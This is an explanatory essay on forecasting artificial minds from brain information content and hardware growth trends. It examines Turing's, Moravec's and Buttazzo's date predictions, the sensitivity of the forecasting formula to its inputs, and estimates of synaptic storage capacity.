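# Predicting artificial minds from Moore's law and the information content of the brain

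## What is the information-content argument?

The information-content argument is a way of forecasting when artificial minds will arrive. A forecaster estimates how much information a human brain holds, or how fast it processes information, then uses the rate at which computers are improving to work out the year in which an affordable machine will match that figure. The forecaster concludes that artificial minds should appear around then or soon after. Alan Turing published an early forecast of this type in 1950, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, the engineer Giorgio Buttazzo and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published others between the 1980s and the 2000s.

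Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A human brain, or a self, contains N bits of information, or performs N operations per second.
2. Affordable computing hardware grows exponentially, doubling at roughly regular intervals.
3. Affordable hardware will therefore reach N in some year t.
4. A machine of that size can be a mind, or soon will be one.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gave a short version of the argument. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (operations per second on decimal numbers) and assumed that computing power doubles every year and a half. He reported that much of the optimism of the time rested on the belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw power in 20 to 30 years (2032 to 2042, counting from 2012) and that software would not lag far behind. The belief about software is premise 4.

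### What N measures

A bit is the amount of information needed to identify which of two equally likely possibilities is the case, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails. Two bits are enough to identify one of four possibilities, ten bits one of 1,024, and n bits one of 2ⁿ.

Bits can measure either storage capacity or description length. Storage capacity is the most bits a system could hold, whether or not it uses them. Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the size of the shortest program that reproduces an object exactly on a given machine. For example, a page of 3,000 characters stored at 8 bits each takes up 24,000 bits, whatever the characters are. If every character is the letter "a", a program amounting to "print a 3,000 times" reproduces the page, and that program needs only a couple of hundred bits.

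A page of random characters, by contrast, almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. English prose falls in between, since spelling and grammar make it partly predictable. The random page therefore has a longer description than a page of prose, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use bits to measure meaning. Hutter similarly points out that a library of all possible books, though enormous, has no information content, because a short program could print every book in it.

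A brain's storage capacity and its description length could differ a great deal. Estimates of brain storage usually count synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell influences another. Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, give the human brain about 10¹¹ nerve cells, each with thousands of synapses, or at least 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Multiplying that total by the number of bits a synapse could hold gives a storage capacity. The description length might be far smaller if much of the wiring is repetitive, but no general method exists for finding the shortest program that reproduces an object.

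N can also be a rate. Multiplying the number of synapses by the number of signals each handles per second gives operations per second, which forecasters state in FLOP/s or, in older work, in MIPS (millions of machine instructions per second). A computer with enough memory but a hundredth of the speed can still run the same program, a hundred times more slowly, while one with too little memory can't run it in that form. So a threshold in operations per second is, strictly, a threshold for a mind that runs as fast as a person's. Hutter separates a "speed explosion" from an "intelligence explosion" on similar grounds, and asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated world would notice if everything in it sped up together.

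The term "Moore's law" is also ambiguous in the hardware side of the argument. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and revised it to two in 1975. The argument requires a trend in price-performance, meaning the computation or memory that a fixed sum of money buys. The two trends moved together for decades because smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, but one can continue without the other, since a chip with twice the transistors may also cost twice as much. Writers often use "Moore's law" for both. Hutter, for example, uses it for a doubling of computing power every year and a half.

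### Hooke's ideas and Wiener's telegraph

People were counting the contents of a mind long before computers existed. On 21 June 1682 Robert Hooke, who ran experiments for the Royal Society in London, gave the Society a lecture on memory. *Time, Soul, Memory* (Taylor-Pearce, 2003) transcribes it in full. Hooke took memory to be a bodily organ, partly because a blow to the head, a fever or heavy drinking can destroy it while leaving the soul unharmed. He supposed that the soul forms an "idea" at each moment, which is a small material body with its own shape and motion. Each new idea pushes the older ones further from the centre of the organ. Hooke had to ask how many ideas there were because material ideas take up room.

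A soul that stored one idea a second for a hundred years, without ever sleeping or losing concentration, would hold 3,155,760,000 ideas. Tiso repeats this figure in *Artificial intelligence and the dream of eternal life*, in a short history of attempts to preserve people as data. Hooke treated it only as an upper limit. He took off a third for sleep, then two thirds of the remainder for infancy, old age, sickness and inattention, which left about 700 million. He guessed that people carefully store no more than a seventh of those, or 100 million. That was still 2,738 new ideas a day, which he expected anyone who looked back over the past month to find far too many. At a hundred a day, which he thought enough, a man of fifty would have 1,826,200.

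One idea a second is 864 times as many as a hundred a day, a difference of nearly three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Hooke used both rates in one lecture because he changed his mind about what to count as stored. He also counted ideas rather than bits, and he had no way of saying how much information an idea contains.

Hooke thought the brain had room for even 100 million ideas, pointing to the number of complete living creatures that fit into a tiny volume. Taylor-Pearce takes Hooke's theory to be partly a reply to the chemist Robert Boyle, who had wondered in print how so small a space could hold so many separate impressions. Some of Hooke's listeners worried that the lecture tended to prove the soul mechanical. Hooke denied this and answered that the soul makes and consults the stored ideas but is distinct from the store. Engel, Loughnane and Williams (2016), in *Robert Hooke,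 ‘An Hypothetical Explication of Memory’ (1682)*, describe the same division between memory, a material organ that one can measure, and the soul, which remains the agent. In modern terms, Hooke accepted a version of premise 1 for memory and would have rejected premise 4.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), did not assume a separate soul. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book of the early 1950s, he observed that the body's matter is constantly replaced and concluded that personal identity lies in the pattern the body maintains: "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves." Because a pattern can be sent as a message, he judged the idea of travelling by telegraph "not intrinsically absurd". Tiso suggests that the idea might go back to Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*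 of 1964, but it already appears in the earlier book.

Wiener knew the message would be long. He estimated that the hereditary information in a single germ cell would fill at least a full set of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and that leaves out everything a person has learned. The obstacles he saw were technical. A probe would have to pass through every part of the body, destroying tissue as it went, while something kept the organism alive.

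He contributed the pattern view of identity, on which a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever someone reproduces the pattern. This is not yet the information-content argument, because he offered no hardware trend and no date. He also did not think the amount of information was the important thing. To describe an organism, he wrote, one answers questions that reveal its pattern rather than cataloguing its molecules. He held that what matters for action in communication is how much information gets through to trigger something in the receiver, not how much the sender transmits. For example, most of the sound of a piece of music reaches an untrained listener's brain, but much of its structure is lost there.

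### Three different conclusions

Here, a mind is a system with general mental abilities, while a self is a particular person or subject. The difference matters in a case Wiener discussed. He saw no inconsistency in one individual forking into two, who would share a past and then grow apart, much as identical twins develop from a single egg. At the moment of the fork, both would have the same pattern and therefore the same N, so counting bits could not show which of them was the original, or whether both were. Two strangers might also have exactly the same number of synapses, but nobody would take them for the same person.

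With this in hand, it's possible to pull apart three conclusions that writers on the subject often run together.

- **The hardware will exist.** Premises 1 to 3 are enough for this. It is a claim about what a shop or a data centre will be able to offer, and a computer with brain-sized memory and nothing in it would satisfy it.
- **A machine will be as capable as a person.** This also requires software, or a way of training the machine, that turns the capacity into abilities.
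- **A machine will be conscious, or will be a particular person.** For consciousness the usual extra assumption is functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, so that any material organised in the right way can have them. For a particular person one needs the pattern view and also a means of capturing that person's pattern.

Someone can consistently believe that a machine will be as capable as a person but not conscious, or that it will be conscious but never anyone's grandmother. It is easy to slip from one of these conclusions to another. Gale and colleagues, for example, use "Singularity" for the point at which computers overtake the brain in capacity, and in the same short paper they discuss computers that might replace humanity.

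### Where the critics disagree

Some critics deny premise 1, that a brain or self contains N of anything. The most radical claim that a self is not a finite quantity of information. A milder objection is that it is unclear where to stop counting. Hayles (1999), in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, takes early cybernetics to show that people construct the boundaries of the human subject rather than simply find them. She cites the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who asked his graduate students whether a blind man's cane is part of him. If it is, his notebooks may be too, and N depends on who sets the boundary. A supporter can answer that the man still has a mind when he puts the cane down, so counting the brain is enough. That reply seems fair if the goal is to create a mind in general, but it is weaker if the goal is to copy this particular man.

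Doubts about hardware challenge premise 2, and therefore premise 3, which is simple arithmetic if the doubling lasts until year t. Gale and colleagues think conventional transistors probably can't shrink further, because engineers cannot insulate components only nanometres across, and they look to quantum computers to continue the trend. Hutter thought growth could continue for many more decades if demand held up. If the doubts are correct, the predicted date would be delayed, possibly forever, but the link between hardware and minds would be unaffected.

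Most of the serious disagreement is over premise 4. Gale and colleagues supply some of the evidence against it themselves, in a list of nerve cells by species:

| Animal | Nerve cells |
|---|---|
| Sperm whale | 250 billion |
| African elephant | 207 billion |
| Human | 86 billion |
| Gorilla | 33.4 billion |
| Bee | 1 million |

Gale and colleagues point out that whales and elephants should out-think people if brain size were enough, and that bees fly, navigate, forage, build and communicate with a million nerve cells. They conclude that programming seems no less important than capacity, yet they still call the Singularity inevitable, citing recent programs that taught themselves to win at chess and Go. The animal examples are not decisive, because nerve cells are a crude stand-in for bits or operations, and a supporter of the argument can say that capacity is necessary without being sufficient.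 But the supporter then has to give up the claim that minds will arrive at about year t, and can claim only that they won't arrive before it. Even that weaker claim is doubtful if bees are any guide, because efficient programming might need much less capacity than N.

Hutter is optimistic because he assumes a strong form of the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) could calculate everything in nature, including the human mind and body. He doesn't argue for this assumption and adds that he could often do without it. If it is true, some program reproduces the behaviour of a human brain, but this doesn't imply that the program fits into N bits or that anybody will find it by year t.

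Other critics would also accept that the program could exist. Those who doubt machine consciousness hold that running it need not involve any experience. Others accept that the information in a person is finite but deny that its quantity measures a self. They can point to the random page, which is about nobody yet takes more bits to describe than a page of a diary.

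## How does a count of bits become a date?

To turn N into a year, a forecaster also needs to know how many bits an affordable machine holds today and how fast that number is growing. Turing's 1950 forecast has a number of bits and a date but no growth rate. Giorgio Buttazzo's 2001 forecast has all of them.

### Turing's billion bits

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits to play his imitation game well. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Playing well meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he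 forecast what a machine could do and left consciousness aside.

Turing calculated a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in, so a wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits. The Manchester computer of the time had a capacity of about 165,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes.

Estimates of the brain's capacity at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing leaned towards the lower values. He also believed that people use only a very small fraction of their storage for the higher types of thinking, and probably use most of it to store visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. His figure of 10⁹ is a guess about how much of the brain's storage is used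 for conversation, and it is a tenth of the lowest estimate and a millionth of the highest.

Turing wasn't worried about the hardware. He considered a store of 10⁷ bits already practicable, so storage had to grow a hundredfold in fifty years, which a doubling every seven and a half years would have achieved. He thought the machines were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

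Turing thought the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. That makes about 1.1 billion digits, close to the amount he wanted the machine to store. Turing didn't explain why he chose fifty years for his prediction, but the figure fits the programming at least as well as the engineering. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

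Turing's 10⁹ bits are 125 megabytes. *Artificial Consciousness* (Buttazzo, 2001) gives 100 megabytes as the memory of a typical personal computer in 1998, so ordinary computers had about that much storage almost exactly when Turing predicted, but no program could yet meet his standard.

### Buttazzo's 2029

Buttazzo, then at the University of Pavia, wanted to know when a computer could become self-aware. His answer starts with a count of synapses:

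- 10¹² nerve cells × 10³ synapses each = 10¹⁵ synapses
- 10¹⁵ synapses × 4 bytes each = 4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 4 million gigabytes

He raised the total to 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes to leave room for the outputs of the nerve cells and other internal states of the brain. Then he plotted the random-access memory (RAM, a computer's working memory) of typical personal computers from 1980 to 2000. It had grown tenfold every four years, and he fitted this line to it:

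bytes = 10^((year − 1966)/4)

For 1990 the exponent is 24/4 = 6, which gives a million bytes, or one megabyte. For 1998 it is 8, which gives 100 megabytes. The year 1966 has no significance of its own, since nobody had a personal computer then. It is just where the line, extended backwards, comes down to a single byte. Turning the equation round gives the date at which a typical machine will have a given amount of memory:

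year = 1966 + 4 log₁₀(bytes)

The base-10 logarithm of 5 × 10¹⁵ is about 15.7. Four times that is 62.8, and 1966 + 62.8 is 2028.8, which Buttazzo gives as 2029.

He called millions of gigabytes of memory a necessary but not sufficient condition for a self-aware computer. People would also need better theories of neural networks and of the biological mechanisms of mind, and he thought it impossible to estimate precisely when those theories would come. His date was only for the memory, so 2029 is at best the earliest possible year. Turing, by contrast, also gave a rough figure for the programming.

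Buttazzo (2008), in *Artificial consciousness*, repeated the calculation with the same caveats. But in his conclusion he reported that many scientists expected computers to reach the complexity of the human brain around 2030, and he identified that moment with the "technological singularity". He was now treating the date when computers would have a certain amount of memory as the date of the event itself. Buttazzo (2023), in *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, went back to describing 2029 as a possible date for the necessary conditions, and asked whether it was still realistic.

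### The formula and its weak point

Buttazzo's equation is one case of a general formula. Suppose that an affordable machine has capacity C₀ in year t₀, and that capacity doubles every D years. By year t it has doubled (t − t₀)/D times, so its capacity is C₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D). Setting this equal to N and solving for t gives

t = t₀ + D log₂(N/C₀)

- t is the predicted year.
- t₀ is the starting year.
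- C₀ is what an affordable machine offers in the starting year.
- N is the capacity required, in the same unit as C₀.
- D is the doubling time in years.
- log₂(N/C₀) is the number of doublings still to go.

The formula works as well for memory as for operations per second. A tenfold increase every four years is a doubling every 1.2 years. In 2001 Buttazzo's trend line was at about 560 megabytes. The memory he needed was nearly nine million times that, or about 23 doublings, which take just under 28 years at 1.2 years each.

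The date depends on the logarithm of N, so errors in estimating the brain's information content change it only slightly. If the true N is k times the estimate, the date moves by D log₂ k years. A thousandfold error is about ten doublings, or 12 years on Buttazzo's curve. In *Can a Machine Ever Become Self-aware?* (2000), an earlier version of the argument, Buttazzo assumed 8 million gigabytes for the whole brain instead of 5 million. The formula then gives 2029.6 instead of 2028.8, and he gave the date as 2029 in both versions.

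D is outside the logarithm, so it multiplies the entire wait. If memory had grown tenfold every eight years from 2001, instead of every four, the 28 years would have become nearly 56 and the date 2057. Riguzzi (2006), in *Introduzione all'Intelligenza Artificiale*, a popular introduction in Italian, retold Buttazzo's calculation and treated tenfold growth in four years as equivalent to a doubling every 18 months, which actually takes five years to give a factor of ten. At that rate from 2001, the date is 2036, seven years later than Buttazzo's. Changing N would cause the same delay only if the estimate for the brain were multiplied by about fifty.

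| Version of Buttazzo's calculation | Year |
|---|---|
| As published | 2029 |
| A thousand times less memory needed | 2017 |
| A thousand times more memory needed | 2041 |
| Memory doubles every 18 months from 2001 | 2036 |
| Memory doubles every two years from 2001 | 2047 |
| Memory grows tenfold every eight years from 2001 | 2057 |

The two kinds of error also compound. On the slowest curve in the table, a thousandfold mistake about the brain shifts the date by 24 years instead of 12. Bad brain estimates have a small effect on the date only because Buttazzo assumed very fast growth. If growth stops before capacity reaches N, there is no date.

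Buttazzo expected someone to accuse him of mindless extrapolation. He had 20 years of data, during which memory grew about 100,000-fold, and he projected that trend 28 years further. He also reported that chip companies expected Moore's law to last only another 15 to 20 years, so at least the last hundredfold increase would have to come from something else.

His reply, which he took from Kurzweil and Moravec, was that computing power had been growing exponentially since long before the integrated circuit. They counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology in the series, and each had arrived about when the previous one ran out. Three-dimensional chips, optical computing or quantum computing might be next. This history is some reason to expect growth to continue. It is much less of a reason to expect the memory in a personal computer to keep doubling every 14.4 months, which is what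 the date depends on. (It hasn't: Buttazzo's line puts a typical machine of 2026 at a million gigabytes.)

### Why the forecasters agree

Buttazzo noted that Kurzweil, Moravec, and Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, in their book *Beyond Humanity*, had all made similar predictions. The agreement seems impressive at first, because they didn't all measure the same thing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He measured speed, and scaled up from the work done by the retina to estimate that 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, would be needed.

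In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that his first estimate, which he wrote up in 1974, was about 10¹² operations per second. Colleagues already found that horribly pessimistic. His later figure is a hundred times larger, but if computers double in speed every 18 months, the increase delays the date by only ten years.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a higher estimate for the brain, an upper limit of 10¹⁷ operations per second. Estimates of 10¹² and 10¹⁷ differ by a factor of 100,000, but at that rate of growth the predicted dates for the hardware are only 25 years apart.

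So the forecasters' agreement is little evidence that any of them has estimated the brain's information content correctly. The date depends on the logarithm of N, so even large differences in N move it by only a decade or two. The forecasters also all assume fast exponential growth in computing, so if that growth slows, all their dates will be too early.

The forecasts weren't independent in other ways either. Buttazzo cited Kurzweil and Moravec for similar dates and borrowed their case for continued growth. But Moravec's date was for the hardware for a machine that matches people's general intellectual performance, while Buttazzo's was for a precondition for self-awareness.

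A supporter can reply that the date's insensitivity to N is a virtue, because neuroscientists may take another century to settle what a synapse stores, and a forecast that had to wait for them would be useless. If the growth rate holds, an estimate of N can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and the date will still be right to within 12 or 15 years. That's a good reason to spend less effort on refining N and more on checking D, but it doesn't make the agreement between forecasters any more informative.

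Buttazzo's 2029 is also a date in *Terminator 2*. He pointed out this "interesting coincidence" in the 2000 version, which he wrote for a book on artificial humans in film, and Riguzzi repeated it. The coincidence is inexact, because the film sets its war between people and machines in 2029 but has the computer network Skynet become self-aware in 1997.

### Why a personal computer?

Buttazzo conceded that personal computers were not the most powerful machines available, and that a network of them, or hard-disk space used as extra memory, could supply the same number of bytes sooner. He thought this would bring the date forward by only a few years. His formula brings it forward by four years if ten machines are linked and by twelve if a thousand are. In 2001, about nine million typical PCs would have held 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes in total, and people already owned far more PCs than that, so if a network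 counts, his memory condition had been met by the time he published it.

Buttazzo may not have thought that a network counts, although in the 2008 paper he wondered whether some form of consciousness could emerge from a large network of unconscious computers. Hard disks are a more awkward case for him, because they are much slower than RAM but he argued that speed probably doesn't matter to consciousness. He suggested that if all our neurons slowed down together, we would perhaps see the world as a speeded-up film and might still be self-aware. By the same reasoning, he thought a machine doing one operation at a time could be conscious.

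Such a machine would be extremely slow. At one synapse per nanosecond, it would take about twelve days to process 10¹⁵ synapses once, while a biological neuron responds within a few milliseconds. Someone who accepts such a slow machine as a mind has no obvious reason to insist on RAM rather than hard disk. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who were asking how much storage a safe AI should have, estimated that the brain holds at most 10¹⁵ bits and priced that much hard disk at about $50,000 in 2017. At five cents a gigabyte, rather than the five cents a gigabit their total implies, it would have cost about $6,000.

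The better argument for a personal computer is that a cheap machine lets many researchers experiment instead of a few. Moravec held that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any researcher. If it was the median, he pointed out, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else could speed up the field.

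The choice of machine greatly affects the date. In a book chapter, Moravec (1998) put the best experimental supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars, at a few million MIPS, within a factor of fifty of his target. With a doubling every 18 months, a supercomputer would reach the target by about 2007, well over a decade before most of the period he gave for cheap machines.

The growth rate also depends on which hardware trend the forecaster measures. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the cost of a transistor fell a hundredfold every decade from 1950, while the computers available to AI workers stayed at about 1 MIPS for 35 years. A forecaster using transistor prices would have found a doubling time of 18 months, but could not have projected a date from the speed of researchers' computers because it was not growing.

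### Why the human brain?

Buttazzo could call the memory necessary only by assuming that nothing with a simpler brain than ours is conscious. He said consciousness seems to be a step function of brain complexity, absent below some level and present above it, and he put the step at the human brain. His only reason was that less complex brains seem unable to produce conscious thought.

If "conscious" means having any experience at all, anyone who believes that dogs feel pain already rejects this. Buttazzo mostly wrote about self-awareness, which is a stricter requirement and perhaps a rarer one. But even if there is a step, the human case shows only that it lies at or below the human level, and a lower step means an earlier date. A bee has a million nerve cells, a millionth of the number Buttazzo gave for a person. If that is enough, and each cell has about as many synapses as ours, his formula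 puts the necessary memory in a typical PC in 2005. If the step is at the gorilla, which has about two fifths as many nerve cells as a person, the date is less than two years earlier.

Turing avoided this problem by choosing a task and guessing how many bits it would take. The guess might be badly wrong, but the imitation game can test it. Buttazzo himself wrote that self-consciousness is an internal state that nobody can measure from outside, so no experiment could show whether he had put the step in the right place.

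### Why four bytes?

The four bytes come from artificial neural networks, whose programmers commonly stored the strength of each connection as a four-byte (32-bit) floating-point number. Thirty-two bits can distinguish about four billion strengths, but Buttazzo offered no evidence that a synapse has nearly that many. Measurements of real synapses suggest a few bits each. Trazzi and Yampolskiy allowed one bit per synapse, while noting that some may store several. Using one bit instead of 32 removes five doublings, which makes the predicted date six years earlier.

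Buttazzo may also have left out a record of which cells each synapse connects, without which a list of connection strengths is of little use. Identifying one cell among 10¹² takes about 40 bits, or five bytes, which is more than he allowed for the strength itself. Unless some rule can generate the wiring, a computer has to store those addresses too, which would double his total to 10¹⁶ bytes and move the date to 2030.

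## How many bits does a human brain hold?

Buttazzo's memory requirement of 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes equals 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Other published figures for the brain run from 10⁹ to 2 × 10²⁷ bits, a range of eighteen orders of magnitude. They differ mainly because they estimate different quantities, and measurement error explains very little of the range. The lowest figure is an estimate of what an adult has learned and can still show in a test, and the highest is the number of bits needed to describe every molecule in the brain. Estimates of how much the brain's synapses could hold, which is the quantity Buttazzo had in mind, fall in between.

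### Counting synapses

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle reported counts of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses for the human brain in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), and many writers use 10¹⁴. The other number in the calculation, bits per synapse, was for a long time more or less a guess, like Buttazzo's 32.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to estimate from anatomy how many different strengths a synapse can usefully have. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs on the receiving cell, and a stronger synapse has a bigger spine head. The number of useful strengths therefore depends on how precisely the brain controls the size of spines. If two synapses that ought to be the same size often differ by half, size can't record fine distinctions.

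To find synapses that ought to be the same size, the team looked for places where one axon (the fibre that carries a cell's output) touches the same dendrite (a branch that receives input) twice. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals and experienced the same activity in the receiving cell, so any difference between them is presumably noise. The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. The block contained 449 synapses and, together with tissue from two other rats, provided 17 pairs to analyse.

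The two spine heads in a pair were nearly identical in volume, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a pair's volumes divided by their mean) of 0.083. When one axon touched two different dendrites, the two spines were no more alike than spines picked at random. Bartol and colleagues estimated a one in 5,000 chance that 17 random pairs would match as closely as theirs.

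The largest spine head in the sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. To work out how many distinct sizes fit into that range, they treated each size as a bell curve with a coefficient of variation of 0.083, and spaced the curves so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time. Each size is then about 17 per cent bigger than the one below it:

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

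log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

(The 1.015 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that take in 69 per cent of a bell curve.)

The answer doesn't depend much on the threshold or the noise. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, and doubling the noise in the formula would give 14 sizes and 3.8 bits. It's less clear that 17 pairs from one region in three rats can represent a human brain, and Bartol and colleagues ask for measurements in other regions and species.

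They describe 4.7 bits as a lower bound, because errors in measuring the spines could hide finer control over their size. It is also an upper bound in one respect, because a synapse with 26 possible sizes holds the full 4.7 bits only if all the sizes are equally common. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same group, checks this by calculating the entropy of the sizes directly. It reports 24 distinguishable sizes, nearly equally common, and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits per synapse.

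At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. East Idaho News' *Human memory capacity comparable to entire Internet, study shows* put the brain's capacity much higher, at about a petabyte, roughly the size of the World Wide Web. Storing a petabyte at 4.7 bits per synapse requires 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, which is above the top of Merkle's range, so the article's figure depends more on a high estimate of the number of human synapses than on the rat data.

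Capacity is also easy to confuse with content. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* measures how varied the synapses of individual rat neurons are before and after training. Scaled up to all the neurons of that type in one part of the hippocampus, the estimate rises from 5.2 million bits to 42.1 million within ten minutes of the training. The paper suggests that the increase may encode part of the rats' experience. It may, but a single lesson for a rat seems unlikely to take 37 million bits to state. More likely, the figure measures how varied the synapses have become, and the lesson itself is far smaller.

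### Wiring, cell state, timing and chemistry

The 4.7 bits record a synapse's strength but not which cells it connects. An essay called *the brain and the web* estimates the size of a list with both. It assumes 10¹⁰ neurons with 10,000 synapses each, and gives every synapse 34 bits for the serial number of the cell it connects to and 6 bits for its strength. That makes 40 bits for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, and 85 per cent of it is serial numbers. (The essay also allows 90 bits to locate each cell in space. It gives the total for this as 120 megabytes, which should be about 110 gigabytes, but either is negligible here.)

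Those bits probably don't all belong in a count of the brain's memory. A computer uses serial numbers to record wiring, but a brain doesn't need them because it has the physical connections. Most of the 10¹⁰ other neurons are also out of any one neuron's reach. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the places where a new synapse could have grown, which is a better measure. If learning can choose one of n targets, the choice stores log₂ n bits. With a thousand targets in reach, that is about 10 bits, roughly twice what the synapse's strength stores. Wiring would then roughly triple the total, a much smaller increase than we would get by counting serial numbers.

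The amount of storage also depends on how detailed the description is. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) sets out three ways of describing every synapse in a human brain. The first gives only the cells and terminals that each synapse connects. The second adds the coordinates of the terminals, and the third also adds their sizes.

An anatomist could also read more from a synapse than the brain can. Many synapses fail to pass on most of the signals that reach them. According to Bartol and colleagues, a synapse that responds to one signal in ten would have to average 1,306 signals to reach the precision they observed, which would take about 22 minutes at one signal a second. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity* likewise distinguishes what an ideal observer could learn by inspecting every synapse from what a network can store and safely retrieve through its own activity.

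Theorists study the second quantity with models of whole networks. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, calculated how many patterns a model network can store and how much information that is per synapse. One limit is that when synapses have only a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) explains this effect and finds that it need not reduce capacity much if each neuron has few enough synapses, which may be true of real neurons. Still, multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by 4.7 bits gives an upper limit on what synapse strengths can hold, and the brain may be able to use much less.

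Neurons also differ in ways unrelated to their synapses, such as how easily they fire. Cook (2026) notes in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* that adding a few bits per neuron for these differences hardly changes the total, because there are only about 10¹¹ neurons. The total would double only if each neuron held about 4,700 bits outside its synapses.

Cook suspects that neurons do store memories internally. Some of his evidence comes from a list by the psychologist Samuel Gershman:

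- The hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks, but memories can last much longer.
- Fruit-fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adult flies, although the relevant synapses come apart during metamorphosis.
- Two neurons must fire within 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other to change the synapse between them, but animals can learn to associate events that are hours apart.

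Francis Crick proposed a way for a synapse to keep its strength while its proteins wear out. A protein could act as a switch that, once on, turns on each new copy of itself, so the setting would survive even after every molecule had been replaced. The proposal is less helpful if the whole dendritic spine disappears.

Other researchers have suggested that memories are stored in RNA, or in chemical marks on DNA and the proteins that package it. Cook himself speculates that the machinery that reads genes also stores memories. He concedes that for most of the proposed stores inside neurons, nobody has explained how information gets from the synapses to the store and back out as nerve signals in the second or so it takes to remember something. But if one of these theories is right, the estimate based on synapses could be far too low. A million bits in each of 10¹¹ neurons would be 10¹⁷ bits, about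 200 times that estimate.

The timing of nerve signals can also store information. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* describes a model in which groups of neurons hold information as repeating patterns of activity. These patterns probably matter more for what a person is thinking now than for what they know, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients generally wake up with their memories. A computer model of a brain in mid-thought would also have to include the activity, but a few bits for each neuron's current state would again add little to the total.

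That leaves chemical signals that spread beyond a single synapse, such as the calcium waves that Cook describes passing between neurons and surrounding cells. A chemical that reaches a million synapses probably adds one number to the description instead of a million. But it might change what all of those synapses do, so a copy of a brain could have nearly all of the bits and still fail to work because a few were missing.

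### Counting what people remember

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, avoided these problems by ignoring the brain's physical structure. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he asked how much information from experience a normal adult retains. Merkle explains that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out.

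He analysed his own and other people's experiments, in which participants read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, the experimenters tested what the participants remembered. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would show up. To allow for guessing, the experimenters often gave the same test to people who hadn't seen the material.

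Test scores can be converted into bits with Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel. Suppose people who have never seen a picture get half of the true/false questions about it right, and people who studied it for ten seconds get 85 per cent right. Each of the second group's answers then carries 0.39 bits of information about the picture. If it takes 50 independent questions to cover everything they picked up, they retained about 20 bits, or 2 bits for each second of study.

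Landauer found that people remembered about two bits a second, whether they were studying words, pictures or music. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 1.5 billion waking seconds in 70 years, so at this rate they would store 3 × 10⁹ bits if they forgot nothing. Landauer also made estimates from how fast people lose long-term memories and from how much information they need for tasks that rely on memory, and these too were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle thought the figure was probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

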